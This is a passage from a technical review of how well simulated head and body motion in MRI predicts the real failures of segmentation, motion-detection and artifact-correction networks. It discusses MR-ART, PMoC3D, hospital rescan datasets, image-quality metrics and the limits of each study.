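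MixUp and AFA together cut the loss by more than half on heart scans, and the two studies of spikes and ghosting suggest why. AFA's alteration has almost the same formula as a spike, so its success against simulated spikes hardly counts as transfer. MixUp lays a faint second anatomy over the first, which loosely resembles a ghost. The gains were smaller on scans from other hospitals than on the simulated corruptions (0.010 versus 0.061 for the heart, and 0.027 versus 0.040 for the prostate).

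Spanos and colleagues compared noise and bias fields as alterations to training images. Both were adversarial, meaning they were chosen to disturb the network most. They trained networks on prostate scans from one source and tested them on six others.

| Training method | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.6 | 70.5 |
| Adversarial noise | 66.3 | 69.4 |
| Adversarial bias field | 72.4 | 74.0 |

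These are mean Dice scores out of 100 on the six unfamiliar sources. Bias fields raised both networks' scores, while noise raised the smaller network's score and slightly lowered the larger one's. This is consistent with the heart experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which adversarial bias fields outperformed adversarial noise. However, scans from different hospitals differ in much more than shading, and neither experiment used scans with motion.

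The best support for pixel-space tests comes from Mielcarz and colleagues. The two encoders that lost most under blur, BrainFM and BrainIAC, also lost most under ghosting and ringing, so a blur test would have identified both. With only five encoders, the two worst would match by chance one time in ten, so the evidence is weak. Noise was slightly less predictive because it also disturbed Neuro-SimCLR, which tolerated ghosting. Neither noise nor blur revealed NeuroVFM's sensitivity to spikes.

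Noise and blur tests take little compute and are a reasonable first check, since a model that fails them at mild settings is unlikely to handle more severe corruption. They don't test how a model handles spikes, ghosting or movement. Finding out whether results on noise and blur predict results on movement would take a few dozen segmentation models, each tested on noise, blur and simulated movement at matched severities. Even the comparison by Mielcarz and colleagues leaves out patient movement.

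## Does simulated motion predict segmentation failure on real scans?

The motion stress tests described so far, including the one by Dibble and colleagues, all used simulated movement. A developer might use one to predict a model's average loss of accuracy when patients move, which of several models copes best, or which particular scans a model will get wrong. A simulation can do one of these well and another badly. Suppose four patients move and a model's Dice scores on them fall by 0, 0, 0.05 and 0.35. A simulation that takes 0.10 off every score gets the average right but misses the large drop in the fourth patient.

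### The same people, still and moving

Bad scans from a hospital archive are a poor check on a simulator because few have a clean counterpart to show how much of a model's error comes from motion. Young children, older people and patients with some illnesses also move more, so the people who move differ from those who don't. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Cardiac MRI Analysis under Respiratory Motion*, add that archived scans mix the effect of motion with differences in scanner, settings and disease. Scanning the same person twice, once still and once moving, removes most of these differences. A developer can then add simulated motion to the still scan and compare the result with the moving scan.

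Nárai, Hermann and colleagues (2022), in *Movement-related artefacts (MR-ART) dataset*, published scans of this kind from 148 healthy adults in Budapest, aged 18 to 75 but half of them under about 25. Each had three 1 mm 3D T1-weighted scans, with every second k-space line skipped and filled in by GRAPPA. They lay still for one scan. During the other two, the word "MOVE" appeared on a screen for 5 seconds, either 5 or 10 times at even intervals, and they nodded once each time, keeping their heads on the table and trying to return to the starting position. Nárai and colleagues chose nodding because it is reportedly the most common head movement and causes most motion artifacts.

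Two neuroradiologists, who did not know which scans involved nodding, rated each scan as good, medium or bad (unusable) for diagnosis. Eight of the scans with nodding are missing, which leaves 141 with five nods and 147 with ten.

Nobody measured how far or how fast each volunteer in MR-ART nodded. The scans also have no expert outlines of the brain, so tests on the dataset usually report consistency Dice between segmentations of the still and the moved scan.

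The motion is also much heavier than in an ordinary clinic. In *Effect of head motion-induced artefacts*, Kemenczky, Vakli and colleagues (2022) analysed 110 volunteers from the same laboratory, whose images are also in MR-ART. They included only people whose still scan was good, which left 177 scans taken with motion. Radiologists rated 91 of these bad, 75 medium and 11 good. In Andre's hospital survey, only 16% of sequences had moderate or severe motion.

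### Copying the nods in software

In *Simulating rigid head motion artifacts on brain magnitude MRI data* (2024), Olsson and colleagues simulated motion in each MR-ART volunteer's still scan in two ways and compared both results with real scans taken while the same person moved.

The stock simulation was TorchIO's random motion transform with 5 or 10 movements. Each movement rotated the head by a random angle between 0° and 15° about each of the three axes, without shifting it. The matched simulation used the study's modified version of TorchIO, which lets the user specify each movement, with phase encoding running front to back as in the real scans. Each simulated nod tilted the head by 15° and lasted 2.5 seconds, passing through a halfway position of 7.5°. The nods were evenly spaced over 5 minutes 16 seconds, the length of the real scan.

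The two simulations differ more in how long the head is out of place than in how far it moves. Three random rotations between 0° and 15° typically combine to about 15°, the same as a matched nod. But TorchIO moves the head to a new pose and leaves it there until the next movement. If the version that Olsson and colleagues used works like the released code, five movements keep the head out of position for about 83% of the scan, and ten for about 91%. Five matched nods take up 4% of the scan (12.5 of 316 seconds), and ten take up 8%.

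To measure image quality, they ran MRIQC, an automatic quality-control program, and focused on three of its scores. The coefficient of joint variation (CJV) is

CJV = (σ_white + σ_grey) / |μ_white − μ_grey|

where μ and σ are the average and the standard deviation of the brightness in white and grey matter. If white matter averages 100 with a standard deviation of 8, and grey matter averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10, the CJV is 18/30, or 0.60. Motion raises it by spreading out each tissue's brightness and bringing the two averages closer together. The other two scores are a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and a contrast-to-noise ratio (CNR), both of which normally fall as the image gets worse.

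To measure the effect on segmentation, they ran six free programs that outline the cerebral cortex, the thin folded layer of grey matter on the outside of the brain. FreeSurfer, BrainSuite, ANTs and SAMSEG use conventional methods, while FastSurfer and SynthSeg+ are neural networks. The results were as follows, where each gap is an average difference between simulated and real scans:

| Comparison with the real moved scans | Stock simulation | Matched simulation |
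|---|---|---|
| CJV gap | 0.015 ± 0.061 | 0.004 ± 0.054 |
| CNR gap | −0.29 ± 0.62 | −0.09 ± 0.55 |
| SNR gap | 0.2 ± 2.0 | −0.7 ± 1.8 |
| r² for CJV, CNR and SNR | 0.017, 0.034, 0.055 | 0.23, 0.24, 0.23 |
| Dice gap, 5 nods | −0.13 ± 0.08 | +0.05 ± 0.04 |
| Dice gap, 10 nods | −0.19 ± 0.08 | +0.02 ± 0.05 |

The Dice gaps leave out BrainSuite, which performed too poorly on the real scans.

### The average loss

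Olsson and colleagues do not state which Dice score they subtracted from which, but the rest of the paper shows that a negative gap means the simulated scan scored lower than the real one. In their image-quality comparison, they subtract the real value from the simulated one. They also describe the stock images as blurrier and worse overall than the real ones, so the opposite sign would mean that the worse-looking images produced better segmentations.

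The stock simulation thus overstated the loss in Dice by 0.13 for five nods and 0.19 for ten, large errors on a scale from 0 to 1. The matched simulation understated it by 0.05 and 0.02. Only the matched simulation could have given a developer a useful estimate of how much these programs lose on average when young volunteers nod on cue.

Image quality in the stock simulation also did not worsen steadily as the number of movements rose from 5 to 10. One likely reason is that TorchIO spaces movements so that the middle one of five can land on the centre of k-space but none of ten can. Dice scores, by contrast, fell between five and ten nods in the real scans and in both simulations. The gap between stock and real scores widened by 0.06, so the stock scores must have fallen by that much more than the real ones. The matched scores fell by 0.03 more than the real ones, so both simulations exaggerated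 the harm of the extra nods.

Image-quality metrics predicted the loss in Dice poorly. The stock simulation's average CJV was only 0.015 too high, about a quarter of the spread between scans, and its average SNR was closer to the real value than the matched simulation's. A developer who checked only these averages might have accepted the stock simulation, even though its Dice scores were far too low.

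### The individual scan

The r² values measure how well a scan's simulated quality score predicts its real one. An r² of 0.23 corresponds to a correlation of 0.48. Predicting the real scores from the matched scores with the best straight-line fit would give a typical error only 12% smaller than guessing the average for every scan. With the stock simulation, the error would be at most 3% smaller.

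Even 0.23 may overstate how well the matched simulation predicts the real scores. The calculation pools scans with five and ten nods, so part of the correlation comes from the general drop in quality between the two groups. It also uses raw scores rather than their change from the still scan. A volunteer whose still scan has low contrast between grey and white matter will tend to score badly on both the simulated and the real moved scan, whether or not the simulated motion is realistic. Comparing each person's change in quality, separately for five and ten nods, would remove both effects.

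The weak agreement has two possible causes, which this experiment cannot separate. The simulator leaves out some of the physics of a real scan, such as the way GRAPPA spreads inconsistencies between lines. It also gave every volunteer the same nod, whereas the real volunteers moved very differently from one another. The real quality scores varied much more than the simulated ones, and some people's images were worse after five nods than after ten. Even a perfect simulator would have predicted individual scans badly without data on how far each person had nodded.

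Olsson and colleagues report r² only for image quality, so we can't tell from their paper how well simulated Dice predicts real Dice for one person. The spread of the Dice gap gives a rough idea, but they don't say whether it describes variation between scans or between programs. If it describes variation between scans, the simulated Dice for ten nods was usually from 0.08 too low to 0.12 too high.

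### How much of the agreement is real

The 15° nod is the weakest part of the matched simulation. Olsson and colleagues set the angle "empirically", without measuring the volunteers' movements, and assumed that a nod took 2.5 seconds because the cue lasted 5 seconds. If they picked the angle by comparing simulated images with real ones, the average was bound to agree fairly well. That agreement would show that the simulator can be adjusted to fit MR-ART, but not that it can predict the loss on new scans. It would be fairer to set the angle on half of the volunteers and test it on the other half, and better still to test it on a different scanner.

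The angle is also three times what Dabrowski and colleagues consider realistic for a head in a padded coil, although volunteers who nod on purpose may go further. The large angle might compensate for effects the simulator leaves out. For example, GRAPPA strengthened the artifacts when Wu and colleagues added it to their simulation, and a larger nod could have a similar effect on the average. The matched simulation also left out the shift that accompanies the rotation in a real nod. An angle that compensates for these omissions on one scanner may be wrong for another with a different coil or acceleration.

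Rescanning also complicates the comparison. A simulated scan is made from the still scan, so it has the same noise and head position. The real moved scan is a separate recording, which the researchers had to align with the still one. Even without movement, two recordings of the same person would give slightly different outlines. Part of the Dice loss on real scans therefore comes from rescanning rather than motion, and motion simulators don't reproduce it.

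Kemenczky and colleagues provide an estimate of this loss. They compared FreeSurfer with three neural networks, FastSurferCNN (the segmentation network inside FastSurfer), Kwyk and their own ReSeg. For each person, they compared the outline on the good still scan with the outline on a moved scan. The median Dice scores for structures deep in the brain were:

| Program | Moved scan rated good | Moved scan rated medium | Moved scan rated bad | Fall from good to bad |
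|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeSurfer | 0.92 | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Kwyk | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| FastSurferCNN | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| ReSeg | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

FreeSurfer's score was 0.08 below a perfect match even when radiologists saw nothing wrong with the moved scan, and bad motion lowered it by only another 0.04. The first column has only 11 pairs, and those volunteers had nodded too, so some of the 0.08 may still come from motion. But if rescanning alone lowers the cortex score by about 0.05, the matched simulation was about right for five nods and slightly too severe for ten. The stock simulation was even further off than its gaps suggest. A second still scan of each volunteer would have shown how much rescanning alone lowers the score, but MR-ART has only one.

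MR-ART also covers only one kind of movement. The volunteers nodded at regular intervals and returned to where they had started, so most of k-space came from a single position. If a patient slides down the table halfway through a scan and stays there, half of k-space is inconsistent with the other half. The stock TorchIO transform simulates motion closer to that patient's than to the volunteers' nodding. It overstates the loss on MR-ART, but might not for patients who settle into a new position. The dataset also provides no evidence about tumour or stroke models, because the volunteers had no reported history of neurological disease.

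### Scans that produce no outline

Some programs stop with an error or return unusable output when a scan is bad enough. BrainSuite failed to process most of the real scans with motion. Olsson and colleagues report this failure only for the real scans and could not explain it. If BrainSuite processed most of the simulated scans, a stress test would have given it a low Dice score in cases where a hospital would have received no result.

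In the study by Kemenczky and colleagues, FreeSurfer failed on five of the 91 scans that radiologists had rated bad, while the three neural networks completed all of them. The table above leaves out those five scans. Counting them as zero would lower FreeSurfer's average to 0.83, assuming the average was about the same as its median of 0.88. This drop is larger than the effect of bad motion on the scans FreeSurfer finished.

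*Investigating the impact of motion in the scanner on brain age predictions*, a study of software that estimates a person's age from a brain scan, ran a different pipeline on MR-ART. Of 434 scans, 27 (6%) failed a quality check on the brain mask or on the alignment with a standard brain. The study then excluded everyone with a failed scan, 20 of the 147 volunteers. This is reasonable for a study of brain age, but in a comparison of simulated and real motion it would discard the failures that matter most.

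### Does simulation rank the programs correctly?

A simulation that gets the size of the loss wrong could still be useful to a buyer if it ranked the models correctly. MR-ART provides little evidence that simulations do so. SynthSeg+ lost the least Dice of the six programs under every kind of motion, real and simulated, so a buyer relying on either simulation would have picked it. But with six programs, the best on real scans and the best on simulated scans would match by chance one time in six.

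For the order of the other five, Olsson and colleagues give the correlation between Dice and the number of nods, which was −0.85 for BrainSuite, −0.79 for FreeSurfer, −0.54 for SAMSEG, −0.51 for both ANTs and FastSurfer, and −0.37 for SynthSeg+. Each figure pools real and simulated scans, so these correlations cannot show whether the real and simulated rankings agree. A correlation also measures how closely Dice follows the number of nods, not how far it falls. A program that always scored 0.98 after five nods and 0.96 after ten would have a correlation of −1, even though its Dice barely fell.

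SynthSeg+ may also owe part of its lead to its thicker cortex segmentations, because Dice penalizes the same boundary error less in a thicker layer. Its cortex segmentations were thicker and smoother than the other programs' and in places filled in the grooves between folds. If the outline of a flat layer of thickness t moves sideways by a distance d, the Dice score is 1 − d/t. A shift of 0.5 mm therefore lowers the score to 0.80 for a layer 2.5 mm thick, but only to 0.86 for one 3.5 mm thick. This affects real and simulated scans alike, so a simulation could correctly predict how the programs rank by Dice on real scans, and the top-ranked program could still miss detail.

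The ranking of segmentation tools on real scans is uncertain. Kemenczky and colleagues concluded that neural networks tolerate motion better than FreeSurfer, because their outlines were more consistent at every level of image quality. On scans from the same laboratory, Olsson and colleagues found no clear advantage for neural networks in general, and FastSurfer scored little better than FreeSurfer. The two studies grouped the scans differently, one by radiologists' ratings and the other by number of nods. One also averaged over many brain regions, while the other treated the cortex as a single structure.

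In the table above, FreeSurfer's score fell by about 0.04 between good and bad scans, and the networks' scores fell by 0.03 or 0.04. The networks already scored higher on the good scans, and they also did better when Kemenczky and colleagues compared repeated ordinary scans of three people, so their advantage seems to come mostly from better consistency in general. A simulation that measures only the loss due to motion would probably show the four programs to be nearly equal, while a comparison of scores on real scans with motion would put FreeSurfer last. Both results would be correct, so a developer has to decide which ranking the simulation is meant to predict.

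### Other models tested on real motion

A different task shows a clearer failure of ranking. In *Estimation of head motion in structural MRI* (2026), Bricout, Kahou and Bouix trained networks to estimate how much a person's head had moved during a scan, using only motion simulated with TorchIO. They tested four versions on both simulated motion and the real MR-ART scans, and for the real scans they compared each version's estimates with the radiologists' ratings.

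| Network | Simulated scans (R²) | Real scans (rank correlation with ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.917 | −0.10 |
| Larger | 0.940 | 0.11 |
| Larger, trained with flips, noise and blur | 0.921 | 0.66 |
| Larger, trained with those and contrast changes | 0.898 | 0.71 |

A developer choosing among the four versions of the network by their scores on simulated scans would have picked one that was almost useless on real scans. The version with the worst simulated score did best on real ones, and the simulated scores were too close together to suggest a problem with any version. Four versions of one network are too few to establish a general rule, and this network estimated motion rather than segmenting images.

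The simulated motion can't be blamed for all of this gap. The simulated test scans came from the same American study of people aged 5 to 21 as the training scans, while MR-ART contains adults scanned in Budapest. Adding noise, blur and contrast changes to the training data made the networks more tolerant of unfamiliar scans, and that alone might explain most of the improvement. Testing the same four networks on the still MR-ART scans with simulated motion added would show how much of the gap comes from the motion and how much from the change of scanner and people.

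Bricout and colleagues also found some support for using simulation to predict average loss. Each additional millimetre of motion lowered FreeSurfer's measurement of cortical thickness by 0.148 mm on simulated scans and 0.124 mm on MR-ART. The agreement is encouraging but partly circular, because the network that estimated motion in the real scans had learned its scale from simulated ones. The reduction per millimetre also varied widely elsewhere, from 0.08 to 0.90 mm in the 12 of 15 real datasets where the relationship was statistically significant.

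Outside the brain, the available studies mostly test segmentation on real motion alone. In *AI in motion*, Westfechtel and colleagues scanned the legs of 20 volunteers while they lay still, moved their feet or tensed their buttocks in time with their breathing. On scans with severe artifacts, a network trained on unaltered images had a mean Dice score of 0.58 (standard deviation 0.22) for the upper end of the thigh bone. It mismeasured the twist in the bone by 20.6° on average (standard deviation 23.5°). Errors therefore varied widely among scans that radiologists had put in the same severity class. Radiologists also rated by eye how closely simulated artifacts resembled real ones, but this does not show whether the simulated ones would have reduced the network's accuracy as much.

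Wang, Qin and colleagues scanned the hearts of 40 healthy volunteers during a full breath-hold, a breath-hold half as long, free breathing and heavy breathing. The resulting 320 volumes were used in a public competition, CMRxMotion, which received 22 algorithms for grading image quality or outlining the heart. Radiologists drew the reference outlines by hand, so accuracy can be measured on this dataset, unlike on MR-ART. To test ranking directly, a researcher could add simulated breathing artifacts to the full breath-hold scans, run the segmentation algorithms on them, and check whether the algorithms rank in the same order as on the scans with real breathing motion.

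Networks that remove motion from images have a similar problem. One in *NIMARC-MRI* (2026) did well on simulated abdominal motion but did not visibly improve real scans, although radiologists had already rated most of those scans as good.

### What a decisive study would measure

None of these studies compares real and simulated loss scan by scan for several segmentation models, and the paired ones used healthy volunteers. For patient p and model m, the two quantities to compare are

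L_real(p, m) = Dice(clean scan) − Dice(real moved scan)

L_sim(p, m) = Dice(clean scan) − Dice(simulated moved scan)

with all the Dice scores measured against an expert's outline. Averaging each loss over the patients tests whether the simulation predicts the average for each model. Ranking the models by their average losses, once on real scans and once on simulated ones, tests whether it would lead a buyer to the right model. Comparing the two losses across patients, separately for each model, tests whether it predicts individual failures.

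Hospitals already produce suitable pairs of scans when technologists repeat sequences spoiled by motion. A successful repeat gives a bad scan and a better one of the same patient, minutes apart. These patients have the diseases that the models are meant to find, and their motion is typical of patients. The sample would be biased towards motion bad enough for a technologist to notice, so the study would also need some scans with milder motion that technologists did not repeat. Some patients should have two clean scans, to measure how much Dice changes without motion.

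The developer would have to choose the simulator's settings before seeing the scans with real motion, because a nod angle chosen afterwards can match almost any average. Scans for which the model produces no outline should count as failures and stay in the comparison.

Predicting which individual scans will fail also requires a record of how each patient moved. Bricout and colleagues describe earlier work in which a depth camera mounted on the scanner tracked the heads of 500 people. With such a record, the simulator could apply each patient's movement to the clean scan, and any remaining disagreement between simulated and real results, beyond ordinary rescan variation, would point to physics the simulator leaves out. Without one, it can at best predict what share of scans will fail, and testing that prediction takes many patients. If a model fails on 5% of moved scans, as FreeSurfer did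 on the worst MR-ART images, 200 patients would provide only about 10 failures, and a simulation that predicted 5 or 15 would be hard to distinguish from an accurate one.

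## Simulated and real motion in correction, detection and training

Developers also use simulated motion to build and test networks that remove artifacts, networks that flag bad scans, and segmentation models meant to tolerate artifacts. Several groups have run the same correction method on simulated and real motion and compared the results.

### How to score a corrected image

Most correction studies compare the corrected scan with a still scan of the same person. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) does this voxel by voxel:

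PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(peak² / mean squared error)

The peak is the highest value on the brightness scale. A gain of 3 decibels (dB) halves the squared error, and a gain of 10 dB divides it by ten.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares patterns. A program slides a small window over both images, computes a score at each position and averages the scores:

SSIM = (2·μx·μy + c₁)(2·σxy + c₂) / ((μx² + μy² + c₁)(σx² + σy² + c₂))

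Here μx and μy are the average brightnesses in the two windows, σx² and σy² are their variances, σxy is their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.1 within a window, adding unrelated noise with the same standard deviation lowers the score to 0.68 with the usual constants, and halving the contrast lowers it to 0.81.

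SSIM depends on how much background a study includes, because a window of air that is black in both images scores 1. If half of an image is air and the brain scores 0.6, the average is 0.8. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare even when they use the same scans. For uncorrected MR-ART scans with five nods, *A Physics-Informed Deep Learning Model for MRI Brain Motion Correction* (Safari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean SSIM of 0.72, while *Motion Artifact-Aware Self-Supervised Representation Learning for 3D Brain MRI Motion Artifact Reduction* (Safari, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.94. Largely the same group produced both figures, so the difference probably comes from how they prepared the images.

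### Three correction methods on real and simulated motion

Wang, Klug and colleagues built a dataset called PMoC3D to test correction methods on real movement. They scanned eight healthy volunteers four times each, once lying still and three times moving on instruction. The volunteers turned or shook their heads, nodded, or moved their chins towards their chests, up to three times per scan. Some movements were slow and some abrupt, and the head did not always return to its starting position. If the researchers saw artifacts in a scan that was meant to be still, they started again. They also released three of these spoiled scans, so the dataset has 27 scans with motion.

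PMoC3D contains the raw signals from every coil, whereas MR-ART contains reconstructed images. Some of the best correction methods need the raw data to estimate how the head moved.

Two of the researchers judged the severity of the 24 scans with deliberate motion. They viewed uncorrected reconstructions in pairs, without labels, and chose the one with worse artifacts. A Bradley–Terry model then turned their choices into one score β per scan, such that

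P(scan i looks worse than scan j) = e^βi / (e^βi + e^βj)

The worst scan scored 2.42 and the best −0.44, so under the model, the worst scan has a 95% chance of losing a comparison to the best. The researchers called the eight lowest-scoring scans mild and the other 16 moderate or severe.

They tested three correction methods:

- Alternating optimisation switches between improving the image and improving the estimate of the head's movements. It involves no neural network.
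- MotionTTT uses a network trained to reconstruct scans of people who lay still. It adjusts the estimated movements until the network's output agrees with the measured data, on the theory that a network trained only on still scans will fit the data well only when the movements are right.
- Stacked U-nets take the finished image and return a cleaned one in a single pass. Wang, Klug and colleagues trained them on simulated movements of at most 2° or 2 mm.

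Alternating optimisation and MotionTTT estimate three rotations and three shifts for each of the scan's 52 bursts, or 312 numbers in all.

The researchers simulated motion in ten fully sampled brain scans from the public Calgary Campinas collection, skipping the same share of k-space as in PMoC3D. Mild motion was one movement of up to 5°, and severe motion was three movements of up to 15°, with small random shifts and rotations added to each.

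All three methods gave clearly better images on simulated motion than on real motion of similar severity. Wang, Klug and colleagues support this with example images and one experiment, but they give no table of each method's average scores. In the experiment, they used MotionTTT to correct eight severely corrupted real scans and eight simulated scans that looked about as bad. One person then compared every real result with every simulated one, without knowing which was which. The real scan had clearly more artifacts left in 48 of the 64 pairs, and the two looked similar in the other 16.

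The 64 pairs come from only 16 images, so they provide much less evidence than 64 separate comparisons. For example, two well-corrected real scans, each paired with eight simulated ones, could account for all 16 ties. However, the matching may have favoured the real scans. In further examples of severe motion, the uncorrected simulated images often hid structures that remained visible in the real ones, yet the simulated images were cleaner after correction.

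One likely reason is that the simulator, MotionTTT and alternating optimisation all assume a rigid head that moves only between bursts, so the two correction methods can represent the simulated motion exactly. A real head can also move during a burst, and the brain pulses slightly with each heartbeat. Movement also disturbs the magnetic field and the recovery of the tissue's signal. No choice of 312 numbers describes these effects exactly, so some artifact remains.

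The change of scanner could also contribute to the gap. MotionTTT's network was trained on Calgary Campinas scans, and the simulated test used scans from the same collection, whereas PMoC3D came from a different scanner in Munich. But alternating optimisation, which needs no training data, also did better on simulated motion than on real motion, so unfamiliar scans cannot explain the whole gap.

### The exception for mild motion

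Wang, Klug and colleagues make an exception for mild motion, where they consider simulation the better test. With real motion, the reference is a separate still scan, which has faults of its own. In one case, the still scan had faint rings that were absent from MotionTTT's correction of a mildly corrupted scan. A score based on the difference between the two would penalise the correction for lacking those rings.

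A short calculation shows why this matters less when the motion is severe. If the errors in the corrected scan and the reference are unrelated, their squares add up. Suppose the reference has an error of 0.03, and one method leaves an error half as large as another's, which is a true advantage of 6 dB:

| Motion | Error of the better method | Error of the worse method | Measured advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
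| Mild | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.1 dB |
| Severe | 0.10 | 0.20 | 5.7 dB |

When motion in a real scan is mild, flaws in the reference image hide most of the difference between the methods. A simulated scan has a perfect reference, the clean image it was made from.

For moderate and severe motion, PMoC3D's still scans are good enough to serve as references. The researchers compared automatic scores with one person's judgement of the corrected images. MoMRISim, a measure they had trained themselves, agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.95, while PSNR agreed only moderately. MoMRISim was trained only on simulated motion, by deciding which of two corrupted images had been given milder motion. Simulated motion was therefore realistic enough to teach a network to rank artifacts by severity, even though it was too easy to remove.

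Scores that use no reference image were less reliable. The researchers asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, to rate the motion artifacts in each corrected scan. It gave a stacked U-net result a nearly perfect rating, apparently because the image was smooth, even though the image had lost a good deal of anatomical detail.

Wang, Klug and colleagues conclude that simulated motion exaggerates performance but can still be useful for comparing methods. That is plausible, but they do not tabulate how the three methods rank on real and simulated scans. With only three methods, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

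### A network that learned from simulated motion alone

In a 2026 study, Safari and colleagues trained a network to recover clean scans from scans with simulated motion, then applied it to scans with real motion from MR-ART. They made the training data by using TorchIO to corrupt scans from two public collections, IXI and the Human Connectome Project, with ten movements of up to 2° and 2 mm each. They also fine-tuned a copy of the network on real pairs of still and moved MR-ART scans.

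The study's main proposal is a different approach, SSRL-MAR, which does not need pairs. One network learns to tell corrupted patches from clean ones, a second learns to add similar artifacts to clean scans, and a third learns to remove them. Safari and colleagues tested it before and after further training on moved MR-ART scans without their still partners. The mean PSNR scores, in decibels, were:

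| Method | Simulated motion | Real motion, 5 nods | Real motion, 10 nods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 21.87 | 26.01 | 24.50 |
| Trained on simulated pairs | 24.56 | 25.05 | 24.09 |
| Same network, fine-tuned on real pairs | not applicable | 27.37 | 26.36 |
| SSRL-MAR, simulated motion only | 23.81 | 25.59 | 24.72 |
| SSRL-MAR, adapted to real moved scans | not applicable | 26.90 | 26.11 |

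The network trained on simulated pairs improved simulated scans by 2.7 dB but not real ones. On real scans with five nods, it lowered PSNR by about 1 dB and slightly worsened SSIM and squared error. On those with ten nods, PSNR fell by 0.4 dB while the other two measures improved slightly, so the network had almost no effect. A developer who tested it only on TorchIO motion would have expected a clear benefit.

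Safari and colleagues write that SSRL-MAR "effectively reduced" artifacts on real scans before adaptation, but its PSNR on the five-nod scans was 0.4 dB below that of the uncorrected scans. Its PSNR was higher than theirs at both motion levels only after training on real moved scans. This training recovered most of the benefit of fine-tuning on paired scans, which is encouraging because hospitals have many moved scans and few pairs.

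Safari and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting to simulated artifacts, and their results on simulated data support this. On simulated movements of up to 3°, SSRL-MAR reached a PSNR of 21.76 dB when trained on movements of up to 2°, and 22.94 dB when trained on movements of up to 3°. A small change in one simulator setting thus lowered PSNR by more than 1 dB, even though the same code produced the artifacts.

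But training on one group of scanners and testing on another may also have lowered the scores on MR-ART, and fine-tuning on MR-ART pairs corrects for both the scanner and the movement. Fine-tuning a copy of the network on still MR-ART scans with simulated motion could separate the two effects. If that copy did as well as the one fine-tuned on real pairs, the scanner would be the main problem. The simulated scans were also more degraded than the five-nod scans, with a PSNR about 4 dB lower, so the network may have changed the milder scans too much.

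Safari and colleagues also tested the effect on segmentation by running FreeSurfer on scans of 20 MR-ART volunteers before and after correction and comparing the volumes with those from the still scans. With five nods, the average error fell from 6.2% to 2.8% for the central part of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, and from 4.2% to 1.2% for the third ventricle, a fluid-filled space. The benefit was smaller and less consistent with ten nods, and the average error for the fourth ventricle went from +0.3% to −1.0%.

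These averages can be misleading because errors in opposite directions cancel. The fourth ventricle's 0.3% average had a standard deviation of 5.4%, so many individual errors were much larger. For the central corpus callosum, the standard deviation was 15% before correction and 14% afterwards. Correction therefore reduced the average bias with five nods far more than it reduced the errors in individual people.

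### Larger gains that are hard to interpret

Safari and colleagues (2025) report much better results on MR-ART with a different network, PI-MoCoNet. One part finds the corrupted k-space lines, and the other repairs the image. The simulated training data were IXI scans with 5, 10 or 15 blocks of three to seven k-space lines taken from a rotated and shifted version of the head, and the centre of k-space left unchanged. On real scans, PSNR rose from 23.15 to 33.01 dB with five nods and from 21.23 to 31.72 dB with ten.

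These gains of around 10 dB call for caution because the paper lists both IXI and MR-ART as data used "to train and evaluate" the models, so real MR-ART pairs may have been used in training. If so, the result is closer to that of the fine-tuned network in the table above than to a test of training on simulated motion alone.

The two error measures also disagree on the MR-ART scans. A PSNR gain of 10 dB should cut the squared error to about a tenth, but with five nods the normalised squared error fell only from 10.1% to 6.2%. The measures agreed well on the simulated scans with heavy motion, where PSNR rose by 8.0 dB, which implies a sixfold reduction in squared error, and the normalised error fell from 2.21% to 0.36%. The MR-ART scans must have been processed or averaged differently, and until that difference is clear, the 10 dB gain is weak evidence.

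Many correction studies still rely on small simulated tests. For example, in *Wavelet-Optimized Motion Artifact Correction in 3D MRI Using Pre-trained 2D Score Priors*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained on 31 people from IXI and held back four for the simulated test. They also tested their method on real clinical motion and describe its performance on both as highly competitive.

### Training on hospital rescans

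Hospital scans corrupted by motion can also be paired with their repeat scans for training. In *Removing Motion Artifact in MRI by Using a Perceptual Loss Driven Deep Learning Framework*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected such pairs from patients at three Chinese hospitals. Each repeat scan was taken within 30 minutes of the artifact being noticed.

The researchers trained a U-Net with extra shortcut connections twice, once on 176 real pairs from Changhai Hospital in Shanghai and once on 784 simulated pairs made from 470 clean volumes. They tested both versions on other Changhai patients and on patients from 411 Hospital in Shanghai and Putian City Hospital. Some test sets had repeat scans for comparison. For the others, the researchers computed only the SNR and CNR of the corrected images.

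| Test set | Measure | No correction | Trained on simulated motion | Trained on real motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changhai, with repeat scans | SSIM | 0.562 | 0.569 | 0.589 |
| | PSNR | 18.71 | 18.61 | 19.77 |
| | SNR | 24.40 | 24.70 | 25.57 |
| | CNR | 30.43 | 35.35 | 40.17 |
| 411 Hospital, with repeat scans | SSIM | 0.620 | 0.624 | 0.642 |
| | PSNR | 20.97 | 21.37 | 20.86 |
| | SNR | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
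| | CNR | 11.62 | 11.76 | 12.39 |
| Putian, no repeat scans | SNR | 32.41 | 32.53 | 32.95 |
| | CNR | 52.02 | 53.68 | 54.54 |
| Changhai, no repeat scans | SNR | 25.70 | 27.94 | 26.21 |
| | CNR | 33.04 | 37.34 | 38.70 |

Real training data had a modest advantage over simulated data, and the advantage depended on the measure. The network trained on real data had the higher SSIM at both hospitals with repeat scans, despite having fewer than a quarter as many training pairs. At 411 Hospital, the SSIM of the network trained on simulated data was not significantly better than that of the uncorrected scans. But that network had the higher PSNR there, and the higher SNR on the Changhai scans without repeats.

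SNR and CNR are weak evidence here, because a network can raise both by smoothing the image. At Changhai, the copy of the network trained on real motion gave a CNR of 40.2, higher than the 37.7 of the clean repeat scans, so part of the increase must come from something other than recovered anatomy. SNR values are close to 1 at 411 Hospital and above 24 elsewhere, so the sites' values are not on a common scale.

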